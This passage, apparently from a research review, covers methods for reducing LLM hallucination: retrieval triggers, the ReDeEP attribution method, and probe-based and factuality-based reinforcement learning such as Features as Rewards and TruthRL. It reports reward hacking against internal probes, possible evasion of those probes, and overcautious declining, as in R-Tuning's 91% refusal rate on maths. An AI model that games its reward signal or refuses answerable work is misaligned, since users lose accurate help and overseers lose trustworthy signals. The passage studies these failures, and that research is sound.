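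Jin, Lu and colleagues (2025) later applied the same idea to deciding whether to search, in *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*. They read the middle layer before the model writes the first word of the answer and skip the search if a classifier is confident. This cut retrieval costs by only 7.1%, and accuracy stayed 5.6% higher.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, extended the decision to calculators and other tools. They found that models call tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The probe may be partly detecting wording, because the hard tasks contain very large numbers or invented names, but the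 AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each difficulty level. Based on this prediction, the software starts the model's reply with a sentence saying whether it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Prompts that asked the model to use tools sparingly either reduced calls by only 4.2% at similar accuracy or lowered accuracy by about five times as much.

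A search trigger could also distinguish between kinds of doubt. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, suggest searching for the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small football club that training data rarely mention, but reasoning longer about the head coach of Chelsea, for whom the data contain several names from different years. They propose two probes to tell these cases apart, but the gains they report, such as 3.3% over always searching, come from triggers based on the model's output. Reasoning also can't help if Chelsea changed coach after the model's training ended.

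*QuCo-RAG* (2025) decides when to search by checking the training data instead of hidden states. It searches if the question names something rare in the data, or if an answer links two names that never occur together there. This would catch a guess about a little-known person's birthplace, but not "Obama was born in Chicago", because those two names often occur together. It also needs access to the training data, which few companies publish.

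A system can also write a draft first, then search for evidence only on the claims that look doubtful. Huang compares two editing systems that received the same evidence for 150 drafts. One raised the share of supported sentences by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's meaning in only 16% of cases. The other, RARR, raised it by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90%.

### Wrong pages, old pages and stored answers

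Looking things up can correct errors that no internal method can. Huang reports that giving GPT-4 organised search results raised its accuracy on FreshQA by 47 points when every statement in the answer had to be correct. FreshQA is a set of 500 questions that includes facts that change over time. Huang also reports that keeping five search results instead of one added 9.2 points, while going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0.

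How much retrieval helps depends on the pages it returns. An old article that names the previous holder of an office matches a question about the current holder perfectly, so a search engine may rank it highly. Some methods make the problem worse by strengthening the page's influence on the answer. Context-aware decoding, for example, compares the model's word probabilities with and without the page and boosts the words whose probability the page raises most. If the old article raises the probability of the previous holder's name from 0.1 to 0.6, the method raises it further, which makes the answer more faithful to the page but more likely to be false.

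Choosing pages by the model's own confidence has a similar weakness. SeaKR keeps the passage that most reduces disagreement, and Jin and colleagues train their ranking to favour passages that raise confidence, but a fluent false passage could also reduce disagreement and raise confidence. Huang cites experiments in which models readily accepted a coherent false account when it was the only one available. Counting agreement between pages is also unreliable, since several may copy the same article. Labelling each passage with its source gives the model a better basis for judgement, but in one system this raised accuracy by only 0.6 points overall.

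The model can also ignore a correct page it has retrieved. Its output confidence may not reveal this, because standard measures of uncertainty sometimes fail to rise when the evidence contradicts the answer (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

*ReDeEP* (2024) traces this failure to an imbalance between attention heads that copy information from the document to the current token and feed-forward layers that add information from the model's weights. Hallucinations tend to occur when these heads contribute too little and these layers too much.

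*ReDeEP* measures how much the document and the model's memory each contribute to each word. For the document, it takes the passage tokens that a copying head attends to most and compares their average hidden state with that of the word the model wrote. A low similarity suggests the model attended to the passage without using it. For memory, it converts the hidden states before and after a feed-forward layer into next-word probabilities and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, the same measure Cheang and colleagues used for fact recall. The hallucination score rises with the contribution of memory and falls with that of the document. This analysis suggests correcting hallucinations by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers while the model writes.

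This correction works only if the document is correct. If the document names the former head of an institution and the model has learned the new one, *ReDeEP*'s score would tend to flag the true answer, and strengthening the copying heads would push the model back to the old name. Huang makes the same point about probes that predict whether a model will follow its memory or the document, since they don't show which source is correct. The system needs outside evidence to determine that, such as the document's date, because the hidden states don't provide it.

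## Training a model on its own detector's signal

Withholding an answer or searching for evidence does not change the model, so it keeps making the same errors. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training software gives each a score, called a reward, then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. Checking every name and date in a page of text takes a person or a strong model with web search, and a training run needs millions of checks. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so researchers have tried using its score as the reward.

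In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train models on their own detectors' signal. They asked five chat models questions about Wikipedia passages and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether the model knew the answer. The best probes were usually over 85% accurate, although the training labels covered only questions that a model answered consistently well or consistently badly. An automatic tool then ranked each model's answers by adding together the probe's score, a measure of how well the answers agreed with one another, and two measures of their similarity to the right answer. Correct responses ranked above admissions of uncertainty when the model knew the answer, and admissions ranked above guesses when it didn't.

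The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. Scores on TruthfulQA rose by 0.8 to 5.4 points for four of the five models and fell by 0.6 points for the fifth. Only one of the four scores behind the rankings came from the probe, and two of the others used the right answer, so the experiment can't show how much the internal signal added.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

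In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) gave probes a much larger role. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting the inside of AI models. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion weights, on LongFact++, the prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote to draw out long, detailed answers.

To get labels, they had Gemma write about 77,000 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about 5 million checkable claims from them and looked each one up twice on the web. It found support for 65% of the claims and marked 23% as unsupported, which the researchers treat as hallucinations. The rest stayed undecided. With probes trained on such labels, the system works in five steps:

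1. A probe reads the hidden states of Gemma's answer and marks which neighbouring tokens belong to the same claim.
2. Another probe reads all the tokens of each claim and estimates the probability that it is false. The software flags the claim if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. Gemma receives the flagged claim in a separate prompt, which presents it as a student's possible mistake. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a sentence or two that could follow it in the answer.
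4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads this new text. One probe on the copy's hidden states estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding another. A separate probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right detail.
5. The training software compares 32 attempts at the same claim and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

In one answer, Gemma credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles. The trained model added that he had won seven, all as a player. In another, it wrote that the European Commission blocked a Siemens takeover of Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. It then retracted this and wrote that it knew of no such case in 2005. Gemini accepted the retraction, but the retraction doesn't give the correct year, 2019.

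In the training data for the reward probes, the untrained Gemma model seldom supplied the right fact. When told that one of its false claims might be wrong, it tried to correct the claim 48% of the time, and only 15% of those corrections succeeded. It retracted the claim 13% of the time, and 69% of those retractions withdrew the right detail.

Since a good retraction is so much easier to write, a model could collect rewards by retracting everything. The researchers therefore aimed for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. Apart from upper and lower limits, a retraction earns

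0.65 × (*p* − λ),

where *p* is the retraction probe's score. The penalty λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions exceed 40%. If *p* is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, the retraction earns 0.52, so a correction pays better only if its own probe scores it above 0.52. Garbled text earns −0.2. Vague text earns nothing, and neither does maintaining the claim.

### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 new prompts, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. In this version the trained model drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes help to choose one. These are averages over three training runs:

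| Set-up | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, writing normally | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, with its corrections left in the running text | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, not counting errors it resolved | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained model alone accounts for 10 of the 58 points. Another 35 come from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer before the model writes the rest. The last 13 are the net effect of the model correcting or retracting about 3.1 errors per answer and wrongly changing about 0.9 true claims.

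The original Gemma already reaches about 31% with the same monitor and its own corrections in the text. Leaving the corrections in accounts for 26 of those points, although it corrected only 6% of the errors the monitor caught and retracted 15%. Later text therefore improves even when most of the corrections are bad. *Features as Rewards*, a summary on Goodfire's website, suggests that the model avoids building on an early mistake and that reading its own corrections may make it more careful. Inserting similar sentences at random places would show how much of this effect depends on the detector.

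Of every 100 errors that the trained model still makes while its corrections are in the text, the monitor catches 56. Of those 56, the model replaces about 12 with an accurate statement, retracts about 20 and mishandles about 24.

Even some of those 12 corrections don't supply the missing fact. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, Gemma invented a 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The trained model replaced it with the true but general statement that he had published his ideas in research papers, and Gemini counted the error as fixed. In another, Gemma cited a study that doesn't exist, and the trained model wrote instead that numerous studies support the point.

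### Cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, at 32,768 attempts per step and $35 per 1,000 searches. Running the probes for those steps cost about $3,818 in computing, roughly 90 times less. That figure excludes the cost of labelling the probes' training data. If each labelling request cost as much as one search, labelling the 5 million claims and 660,000 graded attempts would have added about $58,000, and the saving on a single run would be closer to sixfold. Later runs on the same model can reuse the labels.

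The researchers also checked whether training had damaged the model. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by one point or less, and MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These checks may not be very sensitive, because the test software probably failed to recognize many right answers. It gave the original Gemma 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Google reports 84%.

A model can also reduce its errors by making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer when writing normally, compared with 63.6 for the original, so a drop in claims doesn't explain its 10% improvement. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 59.1. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers written without corrections and preferred the trained model's answer in 508.

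The corrections derailed about 3% of answers. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the model corrected a detail and later retracted its claim that the case existed. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

The main weakness of the evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will learn to reward it and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked over 500 labels by hand but don't report how many were wrong. In Obeso and colleagues' similar pipeline, which used a different model as labeller, a person agreed with 84% of the labels. The results also cover just one model, on prompts that ask for as many details as possible, and come from a company with a commercial interest in the method.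 No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

### When the detector becomes the target

Training a model against a detector can teach it to satisfy the detector instead of being accurate. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this mainly by having the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model. The trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states, so it has to change what it writes. They also had the original Gemma judge whether each response was readable and specific, and penalised the trained model for drifting far from the original's word probabilities.

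After training, the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. When the probes used those states to choose the best of 32 attempts at each flagged claim, the chosen attempts corrected 22.9% of the caught errors and retracted 32.4%. With the frozen copy's hidden states, the figures were 22.7% and 32.7%. Training had therefore not degraded the signal, and a developer needs to run only the trained model.

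That test can't rule out that the model is producing text that a frozen probe misclassifies. Gemini's grades are better evidence, because they were not part of the reward and still improved during training. The share of caught errors that the model corrected at the first attempt rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it retracted rose from 13% to 36%. The researchers acknowledge that further training might teach the model to evade the probes.

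In one respect, the model did learn to follow the reward at the expense of accuracy. About 15% of the monitor's flags fall on true claims, which the model should maintain. Before training, Gemma maintained 37% of them. Training gave no reward for maintaining a claim, and afterward the model maintained almost none. In one example, it had given false details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court tax case, and it retracted the case itself rather than just the details. The 58% figure subtracts true claims that the model changes, but a reader of a legal answer might mind losing a real case more than keeping an invented detail.

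The quality of the reward signal matters a great deal. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's own verdicts on its corrections as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training. They also compared Gemma's verdicts with the probes without any training, by having the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim and using each signal to choose among them. Choosing by the probes corrected 14% of the caught errors and retracted 20%, while choosing by Gemma's ratings out of ten corrected 6% and retracted 16%.

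*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) extends the use of internal signals as rewards to answers based on documents. A frozen critic estimates the risk of hallucination from the sizes of attention-head outputs, and a penalty based on this estimate is subtracted from the reward for matching the reference answer.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), a study of robot control, found the opposite of what Prasad and colleagues found. Software could easily choose actions that scored much higher on an internal signal, but the robot did not succeed at its tasks more often. A signal can therefore track success in ordinary use and still be a poor target. Its use as a reward has to be tested separately, with a measure of success that the reward doesn't use.

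### Rewards that need no internal signal

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning against hallucination relies on outside knowledge to judge answers. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia. In its method, RLFH, the model splits its answer into single statements, compares each with retrieved passages and labels it on a five-step scale from correct to wrong. The model also rates how informative each statement is, because otherwise it could avoid errors by saying very little. The reward for accuracy goes to the last token of each statement, so the model learns which part of the answer was wrong.

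Much of the gain comes from this precision. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct statements, averaged over three sets of prompts, rose from 63.9% to 68.6%. Giving one total reward for the whole answer raised it only to 64.7%. Inference-Time Intervention, the steering method of Li and colleagues, reached 64.6% in the same comparison.

On biographies, the trained Llama made 11.0 false statements per answer instead of 12.5, a drop of 12%. Qwen2.5-7B made a third fewer, but it also made 16% fewer correct statements and answered 59% of the prompts instead of 73%. Llama's drop is close to the 10% that Prasad and colleagues got from training alone, although the models, prompts and graders differ. Neither team trained the same model with both kinds of reward, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using a probe, which needs less compute. Wen and colleagues point out that in RLFH, a model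 that judges itself may approve its own errors.

For short questions with known answers, the reward can be even simpler. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with its confidence target set to 0.5.

The training method compares each response with others to the same question. Suppose the model answers a question twice, once with "I don't know" and once with a false name. The usual scoring gives −1 to anything but a right answer, so the model learns nothing from comparing the two. The new rule gives 0 to "I don't know" and −1 to the false name, so training makes "I don't know" more likely. A right answer scores higher than either, so if one of the responses is right, training favours answering.

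The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on one question set and tested it on that set and three others. The table shows averages over all four.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Trained, no credit for declining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
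| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Trained, no credit for declining | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Trained with TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the prompt included no documents, TruthRL turned most of the wrong answers into refusals and lowered the number of right answers by about one per 100 questions. It did not teach the model new facts. Right answers became more common only when the prompt included documents, which could supply the missing facts.

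Wei and colleagues also varied the credit for declining to answer. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 means that answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. On the question set used for training, with documents, this change reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also reduced right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Lowering the credit to −0.5 raised right answers by only about one point and raised wrong answers to 26.9%. These results come from one judge model, but two other judge models gave hallucination rates for the standard version within about a point of the first model's.

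The TruthRL paper tested a variant that labels questions by what the model knows before training, much as CASAL does. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each question, marked it as unknown if none was right, and rewarded the model for declining the unknown questions. This lowered the average score, right answers minus wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels being fixed before training, while what the model can answer changes as it learns. Fixed labels can also teach a model to decline far too often. R-Tuning, which trains a model to write "I don't know" on questions labeled this way, made Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B more cautious on trivia, but the tuned model declined 91% of the problems in a school mathematics test. The model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.
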